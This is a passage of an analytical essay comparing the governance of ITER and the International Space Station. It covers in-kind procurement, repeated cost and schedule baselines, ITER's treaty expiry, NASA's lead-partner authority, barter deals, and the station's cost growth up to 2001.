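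Technicians replaced the pipes with ones made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. They removed two millimetres of metal from the panels near the welds to get rid of the remaining chloride. Elsewhere they stripped the silver coating and polished the bare surface so that it would still reflect heat. They tested the repaired panels for leaks in a vacuum chamber. ITER also ordered at least three new shield sectors as a precaution.

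Both repair campaigns added to the project's delays before ending in 2026. The new pipes total about 11 kilometres, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, a Ukrainian news report based on ITER's newsletter. By early October 2026, the last vessel sector, one of Europe's, had reached the site, and six of the nine modules were in the pit.

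### How much of the trouble came from dividing the work

The shield is the easiest case to judge because Korea was responsible for all of it. Responsibility for the faulty pipes was not split between members, and chloride would have cracked the same steel in a project with one owner. The solenoid module was also damaged at a single supplier in one country.

It is harder to tell how much using two manufacturers and a late design contributed to the deviations in the vessel. The vessel is twice as large in every direction as any earlier fusion vessel, and welding distorts steel, so a national project could easily have had bad edges too. At least six sectors needed repair, and Europe made only five and Korea four, so the fault cannot lie with one manufacturer. But two manufacturers working from a late design were less likely to produce matching edges than one manufacturer with a finished design.

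The disputes over design changes are a clearer case, because the project's structure caused the harm. Even so, the most important division was between headquarters, which specified the work, and the agency that paid for it. Europe was responsible for nearly all of the buildings by itself and still fell years behind. A national project could expect similar trouble if one body set requirements and another had to pay for them, though it would normally have a minister who could settle the dispute.

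### What the members gain and what the project loses

The usual argument for in-kind procurement is that every member learns how to build a fusion reactor. The treaty already requires members to share the results, but drawings of a magnet don't give a member experience in manufacturing one. The argument's weakness is that each member gains this experience only with the parts it makes. India, for example, gained none with the magnets.

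Some evidence suggests that industry has benefited. Le Den and colleagues report that more than a third of European firms working on ITER had developed new technologies as a result, and about a quarter had found new business opportunities. They also cite an impact assessment that attributes 34,000 job-years to the European spending. However, the firms were assessing their own success, and the jobs figure does not show what the same money would have done elsewhere.

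The political argument is stronger. A legislature will more readily pay for a factory in its own country than send the same amount to an office in France, and it will find the project harder to cancel once the factory is running. The inefficiency may have been worth it if ITER would not have gone ahead otherwise.

A drawback of in-kind procurement is the very large number of interfaces it creates. The divertor, which removes heat and exhaust at the bottom of the vessel, has 54 cassettes. Japan makes their outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the cassette bodies, and Russia the domes. All of these go to China for assembly and then to France. Europe also has to fit 22 diagnostic systems from seven organisations into the ports assigned to it.

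Even administrative changes to the procurement arrangements are difficult. ITER signed the first arrangements in 2007 and 2008, before it had standard procedures. When it began updating them in 2013, it needed a separate amendment with each of the seven agencies, the ITER Organization said at the time.

ITER's central organisation has weak authority for the same reason. Under the treaty text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Director-General must ensure the quality of all components, including those he does not buy. The 2006 understandings let him take technical control of a contract, or take over the purchase entirely, but only if the domestic agency agreed or had failed to deliver.

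The negotiators saw the danger and wrote that the ITER Organization should buy any package that needed close design integration or installation on site. They set aside about 11% of the construction value for central purchases. The principle was sound, but they applied it too narrowly. They could have assigned the divertor to one buyer and still left each member a major system to build at home.

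## Setting a cost and schedule baseline and keeping to it: ITER since 2001

ITER's members divided up the work of building the reactor before its design was finished. When they signed the treaty in 2006, the United States understood that the design was 80 to 90% complete, according to GAO. American officials said it turned out to have been about 40% complete. Any cost estimate based on such an incomplete design is largely a guess. The project has replaced its baseline three times since 2006.

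For each baseline, the table gives the dates of first plasma and deuterium-tritium operation. First plasma is when the reactor first produces a plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. Deuterium-tritium operation, which uses two heavy forms of hydrogen as fuel, comes years later. ITER needs this fuel to reach its main goal, a plasma that releases ten times as much power as the machine puts into heating it. The figures since 2010 come mainly from GAO, Kramer and ITER (2024).

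| Baseline | Construction cost | Price year | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design | About $5 billion | 2002 | – | – |
| 2006 treaty | 3,577.7 kIUA, or about €5.4 billion | 2008 exchange rate | 2016 | – |
| July 2010 | About €13 billion, scaled up from Europe's share | Not stated | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | €18–22 billion to first plasma | Not stated | December 2025 | 2032 in the April draft, then 2035 |
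| 2024 | About €5 billion more than the 2016 plan | Not stated | Dropped; research operation starts in 2034 | 2039 |

The costs are much less certain than the dates. The 2010 baseline had no official total cost. The Congressional Research Service gives the original cost as $10 billion after inflation in one passage and $12 billion before inflation in another. GAO notes that the $5 billion figure was meant for working out each member's share, not as a budget, so measuring today's cost against it will overstate the overrun.

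In both 2006 and 2010, first plasma was scheduled for ten years later, and in 2016 it was scheduled for nine and a half years later. In 2024, the start of operation was scheduled for ten years later.

The planned date for deuterium-tritium operation gives a more favorable picture, and probably a fairer one. It slipped by eight years in the six years between the 2010 and 2016 baselines, so the project was getting further from its goal. Between 2016 and 2024 it slipped by another four years, which was less than the time that had passed, so the goal got closer.

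### What each revision blamed

The 2010 baseline followed an international design review in 2007 that called for extensive changes. The ITER Organization could not tell the members exactly what to build until it had worked out these changes.

The 2013 management assessment made the case for replacing the 2010 schedule and blamed ITER's leaders. According to GAO, the assessment found that senior managers had insisted on keeping the official dates even when staff had produced more realistic ones, and that staff could not openly challenge them. The schedule did not reflect a 30-month delay in preparing the site. By 2013, the US Department of Energy no longer believed the 2020 date for first plasma and was planning on 2023, with another year in reserve.

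An official date that nobody believes harms a project like ITER. The department could not set a baseline for its own components because they depended on an international schedule that it knew was wrong. Members in that position have to make up their own dates, which will not match.

Bernard Bigot's team then drew up the 2016 baseline. Kramer reports that the outside reviewers praised Bigot and found no major problems with the plan, but warned that its cost and dates included no contingency and could not yet be considered reliable, because "some risks will inevitably materialize". The April draft assumed that members could pay whatever the schedule required. In June the Council approved a date of December 2025 for first plasma and called the schedule "challenging but technically achievable", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

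This schedule seems to have been unrealistic. It had no contingency, so it could hold only if nothing important went wrong during more than nine years of building a reactor unlike any before it.

World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* lists several setbacks: the pandemic, the difficulties of first-of-a-kind parts, and defects in the vacuum vessel and thermal shield. But Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot, said in October 2023 that ITER would have missed the 2025 date even without the defects and the pandemic. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports that in July 2024 he called the planning he had inherited "too optimistic" and said that ITER could have foreseen some of the manufacturing and assembly risks better.

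Part of the 2024 cost increase came from ITER's decision to make the wall facing the plasma from tungsten instead of beryllium, which erodes more easily and is toxic to workers. The Congressional Research Service estimates the cost of that change at about $1 billion, roughly a fifth of the total increase.

### Dropping the symbolic first plasma

The first plasma of the 2016 plan would have been a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of ITER's full plasma current of 15 megaamperes. Becoulet describes the plan as designed to reach any symbolic plasma as rapidly as possible, although some key components would not be available. The 2016 reviewers had also said that ITER could keep the 2025 date only by postponing work on components for the deuterium-tritium stage. ITER would have run briefly as a partial machine, then gone through four more stages of assembly before reaching full current in 2033.

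The 2024 plan leaves out the symbolic test. Workers will install more of the machine, and test more of it in advance, before they switch it on. The new sequence is:

1. Research operation starts in 2034 and lasts 27 months.
2. Experiments with deuterium alone produce fusion reactions in 2035, about when the old plan had them.
3. The magnets reach full energy in 2036, three years later than in the old plan.
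4. The reactor shuts down for further assembly.
5. Deuterium-tritium operation starts in 2039, four years later than in the old plan.

ITER is nine or four years late against its 2016 plan, depending on which milestone is compared. Barabaschi (2024), in *The ITER Project*, compared the two schedules and stressed the delays of three and four years, on the grounds that the old first plasma had minimal scientific value. He is right about the science, but ITER had spent eight years telling the public and its members' parliaments that the reactor would start in 2025, and they were entitled to take the date seriously. Managers who make a ceremonial event their main public milestone will be tempted to arrange the work around it, as ITER's were.

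The new plan's cost is less clear than its dates. According to Physics World, Barabaschi put the extra cost at €5 billion and declined to give a total. Adding €5 billion to the 2016 range gives €23–27 billion, but the two figures use different years' prices, and the 2016 range covered costs only up to first plasma.

The members were also slow to commit themselves. Barabaschi presented the plan to the Council in June 2024, and the project used it as a "working reference" while the members studied it, according to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. In November the Council endorsed the "overall approach", approved a 2025 budget that fitted it, and asked for lower costs and risks (ITER, 2024). The Council presumably endorsed the approach first because that was easier than agreeing to pay another €5 billion.

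### Testing the $65 billion estimate

The Department of Energy's 2018 estimate of $65 billion was based on an American contribution of $6.4 billion, but the United States pays one eleventh of the construction cost, which implies a total of about $70 billion. The department may have rounded the American share to a tenth and multiplied $6.5 billion, the top of the range as GAO had reported it, by ten.

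The next table uses figures from Physics Today to test the department's assumption that other members' costs match American ones. It starts first from the American estimate and then from the European one.

| Method | Cost of the whole project |
|---|---|
| American estimate of $6.4 billion, times eleven | $70 billion |
| The same, without a 50% contingency | $47 billion |
| European estimate of $14.5 billion, scaled up from Europe's 45% share | $32 billion |
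| The same, with costs 15–20% lower in China, India, Russia and South Korea | $30 billion |
| The same, also without Europe's 10% contingency | $27 billion |
| ITER's own figure | $22 billion |

The $47 billion is a lower limit, because the department applies its contingency only to remaining work. Contingency therefore explains at most about half of the gap between the American and European starting points. With contingency removed from both, the American contribution still costs about 60% more per unit of share than the European one.

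One explanation, which ITER offered at the time, is that American prices were higher. Another is that the calculation also depends on the values credited in 2006 being equally wrong for every component. If the United States happened to take on parts that the designers had badly undervalued, its overrun is real but is a poor guide to the cost of a Chinese correction coil.

ITER's figure also looks low, since every estimate that starts from Europe's costs is higher. Exchange rates explain some of the difference. Bigot first gave Congress the $22 billion figure in 2016, when it was worth about €20 billion. By 2018, €20 billion was worth about $24 billion.

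The department should still have known better than to extrapolate from its own costs. Two years earlier, according to Kramer, ITER had made the same calculation in a draft document for Congress, using the American estimate at the time, and had called the result of $49.5 billion "highly inaccurate". The undersecretary who gave the $65 billion figure also told the senators that ITER's cost estimates were "reasonable". His audience probably did not mind the contradiction, because the subcommittee's chair and its senior Democrat had already tried three times to cut ITER's American funding to zero.

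### The American contribution, from $1.1 billion to $6.5 billion

The estimated cost of the American share of ITER is a better guide to cost growth than any figure for the whole project, because one government produced the estimate throughout and had to explain the changes.

| Date of estimate | American contribution | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $1.122 billion | 2013 |
| 2008 | $1.45–2.2 billion | 2017 |
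| August 2013, project office | $3.915 billion | 2033 |
| August 2013, internal review | $4–6.5 billion | – |
| December 2023 | $6.5 billion, in 2023 dollars | 2040 |

GAO breaks down the full rise from $2.2 billion to $3.915 billion. The hardware estimate rose by $770 million as designs became more complete. The project office added $681 million in contingency, $544 million for delays, $348 million for larger cash payments to ITER and $39 million for extra components. It also dropped the 2008 figure's $667 million allowance for poorly understood risks.

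The United States caused some of the delay itself. The department planned to spend a flat $225 million a year on ITER, without adjusting for inflation, so that the project would not take too much of its budget. This limited annual spending but raised the total cost, because it stretched out the work, made purchasing less efficient and kept staff on the payroll for longer. For fiscal year 2015 the department then asked Congress for only $150 million.

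In 2013, internal reviewers put the top of their range at $6.5 billion because they thought the project office had been too optimistic about risk. Four of the ten outside experts GAO interviewed called the range overstated and unrealistic. Ten years later the department settled on $6.5 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is somewhat below the top of the reviewers' range, but the reviewers were much closer than the project office. The 2008 estimate was $2.1–3.2 billion in 2023 dollars, so the real cost has at least doubled since then.

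The large contingency in the American estimate has been useful. When ITER announced another €5 billion in costs in 2024, the Department of Energy said that its contribution would still fit within the $6.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The estimate leaves out a large item, the 13% of the cost of operating ITER and eventually dismantling it that the United States has also agreed to pay.

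### Performance since 2023

Barabaschi reorganised the project in 2023 and renegotiated the assembly contracts. The clearest result is in the assembly pit, where workers are installing the nine sector modules. The modules are on the critical path, so any delay to them delays the whole project.

Barabaschi dates the installation of the first three modules to April, June and November 2025. Workers installed the fifth in May 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the sixth in late July, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). ITER plans to install the seventh in early December 2026 and the last in mid-2027 instead of December 2027, 24tv.ua reports. The new date looks achievable, since it allows nearly four months per module and workers installed the first six in about 15 months, or about one every three months. The final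 vessel sector, delivered in October 2026, still needs its thermal shield and magnet coils.

In June 2026, the ITER Council was pleased with progress under Baseline 2024, but the ITER Organization gave no values for the schedule and cost indices, which had both been above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. The Council also welcomed the French nuclear regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from national rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. The Council's next regular meeting is in November 2026.

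The early modules are the best evidence of progress, because it is easy to verify that a 1,100-tonne module is in the pit. The project has recovered from a serious manufacturing failure and is now doing its most urgent work faster than it promised, which would have surprised most people who followed ITER in 2022.

The indices deserve less weight. Barabaschi counts them from January 2024 but did not present the baseline until June, so the planners already knew how the first few months had gone. A cost index of 1.15 means that the work cost about 13% less than planned, which could reflect good management or a generous plan. Barabaschi would have had good reason to leave some slack after 2016, but slack makes a good score less impressive.

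Much of the difficult work is also still ahead. After the last module is in place, welders have to join the nine sectors into a ring, and other teams have to fit the equipment inside it and make everything run together. The first phase of assembly is due to end in 2033, according to UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*, about six years after the last module is in place. The six months gained at the start will help, but one bad leak could delay the work by that much.

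### The treaty expires in 2042

The ITER treaty entered into force on 24 October 2007 for 35 years, so it expires on 24 October 2042. It reserves the last five years for deactivation (making the reactor safe before dismantling), which would begin in October 2037.

ITER is being built for deuterium-tritium experiments, which are due to start in 2039. Under the present treaty, it would have to begin permanent deactivation more than a year before then. Even if the members skipped deactivation, they would have less than four years for the experiments.

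The original plan fit the treaty's 35 years, with about ten years for construction, 20 for operation and five for deactivation. Construction has since taken most of the time meant for operation. If ITER starts in 2034 and operates for the full 20 years, operation will end in 2054 and deactivation in 2059, 17 years after the treaty expires. A ten-year extension would allow a little over eight years of deuterium-tritium operation, ending in October 2047.

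The members will very likely extend the treaty, since it would make little sense to spend more than €20 billion on a reactor and close it before the main experiment. But every member has to agree. By the mid-2030s they will have paid for most of the machine and will badly want to use it, so a government with an unrelated grievance could demand concessions in return for its consent. ITER's founders could have avoided this by having the treaty's term run from the day the reactor starts operating instead of the day the treaty entered into force.

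## Giving one partner the lead: the International Space Station agreements

The founders of the International Space Station put one partner, NASA, in charge. NASA chairs the main boards and decides most technical questions when the partners cannot agree. It also pays about three quarters of the operating costs it shares with Europe, Japan and Canada.

### Three layers of agreement

The top layer of the station's agreements is the Intergovernmental Agreement, a treaty of January 1998, which Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces. It settles who leads, who owns what and who is liable for damage. It treats the eleven European governments as a single partner, so the station has five partners.

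The four memoranda under the treaty establish the management boards, each partner's share of station use and the rules on operating costs. NASA is the only agency that signed all four.

The bottom layer consists of implementing arrangements, in which NASA and another agency agree on details such as what hardware one will supply in return for a launch. Bartoe (2005), writing from inside NASA in *Second-Tier Agreements in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*, says this structure proved essential to the programme's success. One reason is that two agencies can change an arrangement by themselves, whereas every government must ratify a change to the body of the treaty. The agencies could also leave some questions for later. When Bartoe wrote, seven years after the memoranda, NASA had not yet signed its arrangements with ESA and Japan on sharing operating costs, which did no harm because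 neither had a laboratory in orbit.

The governments also began working under the treaty before ratifying it, through a provisional arrangement that took effect the day they signed.

### What NASA can decide

The treaty makes the United States responsible for managing the whole programme, for engineering the modules into one working station, for overall safety requirements and for planning operations. Each other partner manages its own modules. It may decide a design question alone if the question affects only its own module and the agreed programme documents don't already cover it.

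NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) describes two boards, both chaired by NASA. During construction, the Space Station Control Board set the design requirements, the order of assembly and the interfaces between modules. The Multilateral Coordination Board oversees operations and use. On both boards, the chair has to seek consensus but can decide without it.

| Decision | What happens if the partners disagree |
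|---|---|
| Design requirements, order of assembly, interfaces | NASA's chair decides. A partner can appeal and leave its own modules unchanged in the meantime. |
| Plans for operating and using the station | NASA's chair decides. A partner can open consultations and leave its own modules out in the meantime. |
| Emergencies with no agreed procedure | NASA decides if there is no time for consultation or consensus. |
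| Political questions | The agencies consult, then the governments. |
| Standards for crew members and their assignment | No decision, since the crew panel works only by consensus. |
| Use of a module by a country outside the partnership, or by its companies | No decision, since all partners must agree. |
| Adding new modules or capabilities | The addition needs the agreement of the United States and of any partner it affects. |

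Suppose NASA wants to change the connectors that carry power to the laboratories, and ESA objects because it would have to rebuild part of its Columbus laboratory. The chair of the control board approves the change, and NASA can start altering its own hardware at once. ESA appeals to a committee whose two chairs, one from each agency, must decide together. Until they do, ESA can leave Columbus as it is. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the heads of the two agencies and then to the governments, which may agree on mediation or arbitration but do not have to.

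NASA can therefore act quickly on its own hardware, but it cannot force a partner to rebuild a module. In an emergency its authority is stronger, because a partner cannot suspend a safety decision by opening a dispute.

*Lessons Learned From International Cooperation*, a 2008 conference paper, describes a more egalitarian arrangement, in which all partners have equal rights in decisions and normally reach consensus. The partners may well work this way most of the time, but NASA's power as chair to decide without them probably helps, because it gives them a good reason to accept a compromise.

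### Ownership, jurisdiction and damage

Each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its nationals anywhere on the station. The patent law that applies to an invention depends on the module where it was made, so an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan.

The agreements classify each module by the partner that provides it, which is not always the country that built or launched it. The memorandum lists Nodes 2 and 3, two connecting modules that Europe built, as American, along with the station's first module, which Russia launched.

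Each country can prosecute its own nationals for crimes on board. If an alleged offence endangers another country's astronaut or damages another partner's module, the two countries consult. The affected country can then prosecute if the suspect's own country agrees, or if that country does not promise within 90 days to submit the case to its prosecutors.

The partners also waive almost all claims against one another for damage, and they must make their contractors and users do the same. If a Japanese cargo ship hits ESA's Columbus module, ESA pays for the repair. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property, or claims by injured people and the families of the dead.

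This rule is sensible because without it, the maker of a cheap valve could face a claim for an entire laboratory, and few firms would take such a contract. The drawback is that a careless partner does not pay for the harm it does to others, although its own modules and astronauts are also at risk.

### Promises that depend on the budget

Under the treaty, each partner's financial obligations are "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds", and the partners promise only their best efforts to obtain the money. A partner with funding problems must notify and consult the others. If it stops paying its share of the operating costs, the partners meet to discuss what to do, which could lead to a cut in its rights to use the station.

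The clause is realistic, because no agency can bind its legislature for decades, and it makes the treaty easier to sign. But it also makes every promised module, including the lead partner's, depend on next year's budget.

### Who may use Columbus, and what ESA owes

A partner earns the right to use the station by supplying part of it. NASA and Canada supply infrastructure such as power and the robotic arm in exchange for a share of the European and Japanese laboratories. NASA's share also reflects its work in managing the programme. The table gives the shares for everything outside the Russian part of the station.

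| Partner | NASA's laboratories | Columbus | Kibo, the Japanese laboratory | Power, research crew time and common operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| ESA | – | 51% | – | 8.3% |
| Japan | – | – | 51% | 12.8% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Suppose Columbus has room for ten racks of experiments. ESA can fill about five of them, NASA almost as many, and Canada about a quarter of a rack. Experiments also need power and crew time, and ESA's share of these is much smaller. If the astronauts outside the Russian part have 100 hours a week for research after maintenance, ESA gets 8.3 hours. It can use those hours in any of the laboratories, and it can buy or barter for more.

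The same percentages determine how often each partner's astronauts fly. The memoranda provided for a crew of seven, with four places for these partners. Six-month stays would give them eight places a year, so a European would fly about every 18 months and a Canadian a little less often than every five years.

ESA also owes 8.3% of the common operating costs, which cover joint planning, the control centres, and the transport of crew and supplies. Its duty to pay starts when Columbus is working in orbit, as do its rights to crew places and to its share of power.

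ESA also pays the full cost of maintaining Columbus, including the racks that NASA uses, and the cost of its own experiments. It cannot recover any of its development costs from the other partners.

ESA pays 8.3% of the common costs and gets 8.3% of the power and crew time, which is fair. But it has little control over how large those costs are. The Multilateral Coordination Board approves a ceiling on common costs and can raise it. On a plain reading of the rules, the board's NASA chair could raise the ceiling over ESA's objection, though ESA could still plead a lack of funds.

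### Russia's separate terms

Russia negotiated a better deal. Under NASA and RSA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), Russia keeps all the space in its own laboratories. It also keeps all the power and other resources it produces, with a few agreed exceptions such as some transfers of electricity. It was to have half the places in a crew of three, and three places in a crew of seven. Russia certifies the safety of its own part of the station and runs its own control centre in Moscow, which works with NASA's in Houston.

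Russia pays the operating costs of its own part of the station and settles them separately with NASA through work instead of cash. According to Bartoe, NASA and the Russian space agency agreed on a balance of contributions in 1996.

NASA still chairs the boards on which Russia sits and makes the final decision in emergencies. But Russia had far more bargaining power than a partner bringing a laboratory several years later, because it was to supply things the station needed from the beginning, including the lifeboats for the first crews. The arrangement resembles two stations joined together, and a delay to an important Russian module soon held up both parts.

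### Launching Columbus without paying NASA

The treaty asks the partners to keep payments between them to a minimum and suggests barter. ESA needed the American Space Shuttle to carry Columbus into orbit, and ESA describes how it paid for the launch:

1. In October 1997 NASA agreed to launch Columbus with its first experiments. ESA agreed to supply Nodes 2 and 3, a very cold freezer, a set of refrigerators for the crew, and support for equipment and software.
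2. In August 2000 the agencies amended the deal because NASA wanted the nodes to take over functions of a planned American living module. In exchange, NASA took over the purchase of American equipment for Node 3. This did not fully compensate ESA, but ESA accepted it because the equipment looked likely to cost much more than NASA had estimated.
3. In July 2002 they amended it again to cover more American changes to the nodes. NASA released ESA from building nearly all of the refrigerators, gave it a credit towards astronaut training, and added ten lockers and ten drawer units.
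4. NASA also dropped a claim from another barter. ESA had promised two cupolas, which are domes with windows, mainly in return for launching five experiments. NASA then told ESA to build only one, but its own side of the bargain stayed the same, which left ESA in its debt.

The Shuttle delivered Columbus in 2008. The target date in the memorandum was October 2002.

The two space agencies settled an engineering bill with lockers and refrigerators. This let them change the nodes twice without either agency having to ask its government for money to send abroad.

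### A service module instead of operating payments

ESA also uses barter to cover its 8.3% share of the operating costs. It first paid with cargo flights by its own supply ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle. Five of these flights covered what ESA owed up to 2017 (Boullé 2014, in *Reproducibility*).

For 2017 to 2020, ESA offered a part of Orion, the capsule that NASA was developing to take astronauts beyond Earth orbit. Under the arrangement, which took effect in December 2012, ESA would develop and build one service module, which provides Orion's propulsion and electricity and controls its temperature. European firms could reuse technology from the supply ship. In return, NASA would cancel ESA's operating costs and some transport charges up to 2020 and provide one extra flight for a European astronaut. NASA also had until March 2016 to order a second module, for which it could pay in barter,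 cash or both.

NASA did not want to depend on Europe forever. The arrangement therefore required ESA to make reasonable efforts to provide the designs, licences and binding offers from suppliers that would allow NASA to have more modules made, possibly in the United States. Boullé, a lawyer at ESA, points out that the text never defined how much ESA had to provide. ESA might think that a guaranteed supply of European parts was enough, while NASA might expect to be able to make the parts itself. If ESA delivered the module but not the information, nobody could calculate how much of the debt should remain, because the arrangement did not value the information separately.

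### What barter solves and what it hides

The main attraction of barter is political. ESA's members would rather spend money on European firms than send it to NASA, and the American side likewise prefers to spend at home. When NASA needed a Super Guppy, a very large cargo plane, to move station parts between its centres, ESA paid Airbus for it. In return, NASA carried 450 kilograms of European equipment on the Shuttle. ESA was in effect paying cash for the Shuttle transport while keeping the money in Europe.

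Barter can also save money. In 1996 ESA agreed to provide computers for Russia's main living module in exchange for two docking systems for its supply ship. ESA only had to make modified copies of a computer system it was already developing, and it says that developing its own docking system would have cost considerably more. Each side traded something it could make cheaply for something it could not, and a project with many capable partners should look for such trades.

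These trades have no visible market price. ESA's members cannot look up how many connecting modules a Shuttle launch was worth, and American taxpayers cannot see what they gave up by cancelling Europe's operating costs. As with ITER's in-kind contributions, any overrun stays in the supplier's accounts. The main evidence that a trade was fair is the agencies' own estimates, and both agencies want their governments to approve it.

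Barter also makes each side dependent on a supplier it cannot easily replace. ESA admits that it takes on the other party's risks, especially delays. Columbus could not reach the station without the Shuttle, and Orion cannot fly without its service module. Engineers would usually prefer to have a second supplier, but some governments may welcome this dependence because it makes a partner hard to drop.

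### One leader or a council of equals

A lead partner helps most with technical decisions that affect everyone and have a deadline, such as the order of assembly or the design of a connector. ITER's Council often waited for consensus even where it could have voted. On the space station, NASA's chair can decide without winning a vote, and everyone knows in advance who will decide. Having a lead partner helps most of all in emergencies, when a crew cannot wait for five agencies to agree.

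Having a lead partner matters much less for funding. The station's partners have no common construction budget, so they cannot deadlock over one as ITER's members can, but they also have no joint fund to help a partner in trouble.

The other partners give up a good deal in return. They cannot add a module without American consent, and they have a weaker claim to the technology than ITER's members do. The station's partners have to transfer only the technical data that both sides consider necessary for the work, and national export laws can prevent even that.

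Most importantly, the smaller partners depend on the lead partner's budget. Under the memoranda, Europe, Japan and Canada were to receive their shares of four crew places once NASA had supplied a living module and a rescue vehicle for at least four people. NASA cancelled both, and in August 2002 it told ESA that it had ended the rescue vehicle's prototype project, to which ESA was contributing hardware and software. The three smaller partners could protest, but they could not overrule NASA on its own hardware, and the larger crew had to wait until other rescue vehicles were available.

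When one partner supplies most of the station, its cancellations do far more damage than any other partner's, though a council of equals could not have made Congress pay for the rescue vehicle either.

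## Keeping a partnership through cost growth and political crises: the space station since 1984

NASA and its partners finished the space station in 2011, 17 years after the original target date. By then the project had survived 25 attempts in Congress to cancel it and two fatal shuttle accidents. It has since survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### From $8 billion to a single vote

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and invited other countries to join. NASA put the cost at $8 billion in 1984 dollars, or $11 billion including expected inflation, according to GAO (1991). The estimate was based on a conceptual design and left out shuttle flights, ground facilities, NASA staff, operations and everything the partners would pay.

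The plan called for an occupied base and two automated platforms, according to the space news site SpaceRef. NASA dropped the platforms and shrank the base, but the cost still rose. By 1991 NASA expected to spend $12.3 billion in 1984 dollars on a somewhat less capable station and to finish it in 1999. Congress caused some of the delay. For fiscal year 1988 it cut NASA's request for the station almost in half, then held back more than half of what remained until June.

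By the end of 1993 the United States had spent $11.2 billion on the space station, according to GAO's *International Space Station* (1998). That was slightly more than the original estimate for the entire project, though no part of the station was in orbit yet.

In May 1993 NASA said the station would cost $31.3 billion through 2000. GAO's *Space Station* (1993) put the figure at $43 billion, plus at least $78 billion to support the station through 2027. A month later the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the funding. In 1995 Representative Richard Zimmer planned to use a new GAO estimate of $93.9 billion to turn the 72 newly elected House Republicans against the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station to Cost $94 Billion, GAO Says*. The Congressional Research Service (2002) counts 22 failed attempts to end the funding in NASA funding bills over five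 Congresses, and three more in other legislation.

### The $2 billion that Russia was supposed to save

In March 1993 President Clinton ordered a cheaper design and asked NASA to consider using Russian equipment. Under that summer's design, called Alpha, NASA would have bought some hardware from Russia, including Soyuz capsules as lifeboats. By November NASA and the Russian space agency had agreed to make Russia a full partner. The US government also hoped that the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles.

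NASA said that with Russia as a partner, the station would hold six people instead of four, assembly would end in June 2002 instead of September 2003, and the remaining cost would fall from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion.

Most of this saving came from a change in what the estimate covered. NASA attributed $1.6 billion of the $2 billion to finishing the station 15 months earlier. It would still have to pay to run the station during those months, but it would no longer count that expense as part of the cost of completing it.

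GAO's *Space Station* (1994) found no net saving at all. The table groups its estimates.

| Effect of Russia's entry on NASA's costs | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cheaper Russian hardware and fewer supplies and spare parts | −0.5 |
| Extra work within the station programme | +0.9 |
| Contract with the Russian Space Agency | +0.4 |
| Two more shuttle flights for assembly | +0.75 |
| Shuttle changes for a new orbit and for flights to Mir, Russia's existing station | +0.25 |
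| Net effect | +1.8 |

NASA disputed the last three additions, which were in other parts of its budget. It also valued an extra shuttle flight at about $40 million, the cost of fuel and other consumables, while GAO used the average cost per flight, $373 million. Even at NASA's value for the two flights, Russia's entry added about $1.1 billion.

NASA had also expected to save $0.5 billion because Russia would supply the Soyuz lifeboats, but Russia then agreed to supply them only until assembly was complete.

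### Paying for backups

Russia's main contribution was the service module, Zvezda, which would house the first crews and provide life support and propulsion. The Russian government was to pay for it but did not provide enough money. NASA began to worry in late 1995, and in 1997 it started work on backups. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) lists what it planned to buy:

- An American control module, to do part of Zvezda's job temporarily, and changes to Zarya, a module that Russia had built with American money. Together these would cost $261 million.
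- A permanent American propulsion module and other equipment to replace Russian supply flights, for about $730 million.
- Goods and services from Russia itself, for $160 million. The first $60 million bought 4,000 hours of cosmonauts' time for American research, as well as storage space.

Buying crew time was a clever way to help a partner that had run out of money, because Russia could finish its module and NASA could tell Congress it had received something in return. But NASA took $110 million for the backup plan from the station's research budget and expected to repay it later.

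Zvezda reached orbit in July 2000. NASA stopped work on the control module that October and cancelled the propulsion module in March 2001, according to its inspector general's testimony, which SpaceRef published. The estimated cost of the whole backup plan had reached $1.3 billion, but NASA never had to spend all of it.

### The growth disclosed in 2001

The $17.4 billion estimate had meanwhile risen to about $25 billion. In early 2001 NASA revealed that it would need almost $5 billion more.

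GAO's *Space Station* (2002) reports that an internal NASA review in May 2000 found $3.7 billion of possible cost growth. In November NASA warned the White House budget office of a shortfall of more than $2 billion, and in January 2001 it gave congressional staff a range of $2.5–3 billion. The figure reached $4.8 billion in May 2001. Estimates do change during a review, but NASA gave the budget office and congressional staff lower figures than its own managers had already seen.

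The analysts who supported an outside review called NASA's habit of managing to annual budgets perhaps the greatest single factor in the cost growth. When one part cost more than expected, managers stayed within the year's budget by postponing other work. Salaries and overheads continued, so each month of delay cost about $100 million. By August 2000 completion had slipped 46 months, to April 2006. At that rate the delay would account for about $4.6 billion of the $13 billion by which the estimate had grown since 1995. The United States made the same mistake with its flat annual budget for ITER.

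Other causes were also American. NASA had raised its estimate of the flight software it needed from 500,000 lines of code to 1.5 million. It had also added a rescue vehicle, for about $1.5 billion, after deciding that a Soyuz could not safely bring home a sick or injured astronaut.

Congress had tried to stop the cost growth with a law that, according to GAO's *NASA* (2001), limited spending to $25 billion on development and $17.7 billion on shuttle launches for assembly. Under the law, NASA could count no more than $380 million per launch, about half of what GAO found a launch cost. To stay within the limits, NASA deferred the living module and the rescue vehicle, which reduced the planned crew from seven to three, and cut the number of American research facilities from 27 to 20.

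### Columbia, completion and the final bill

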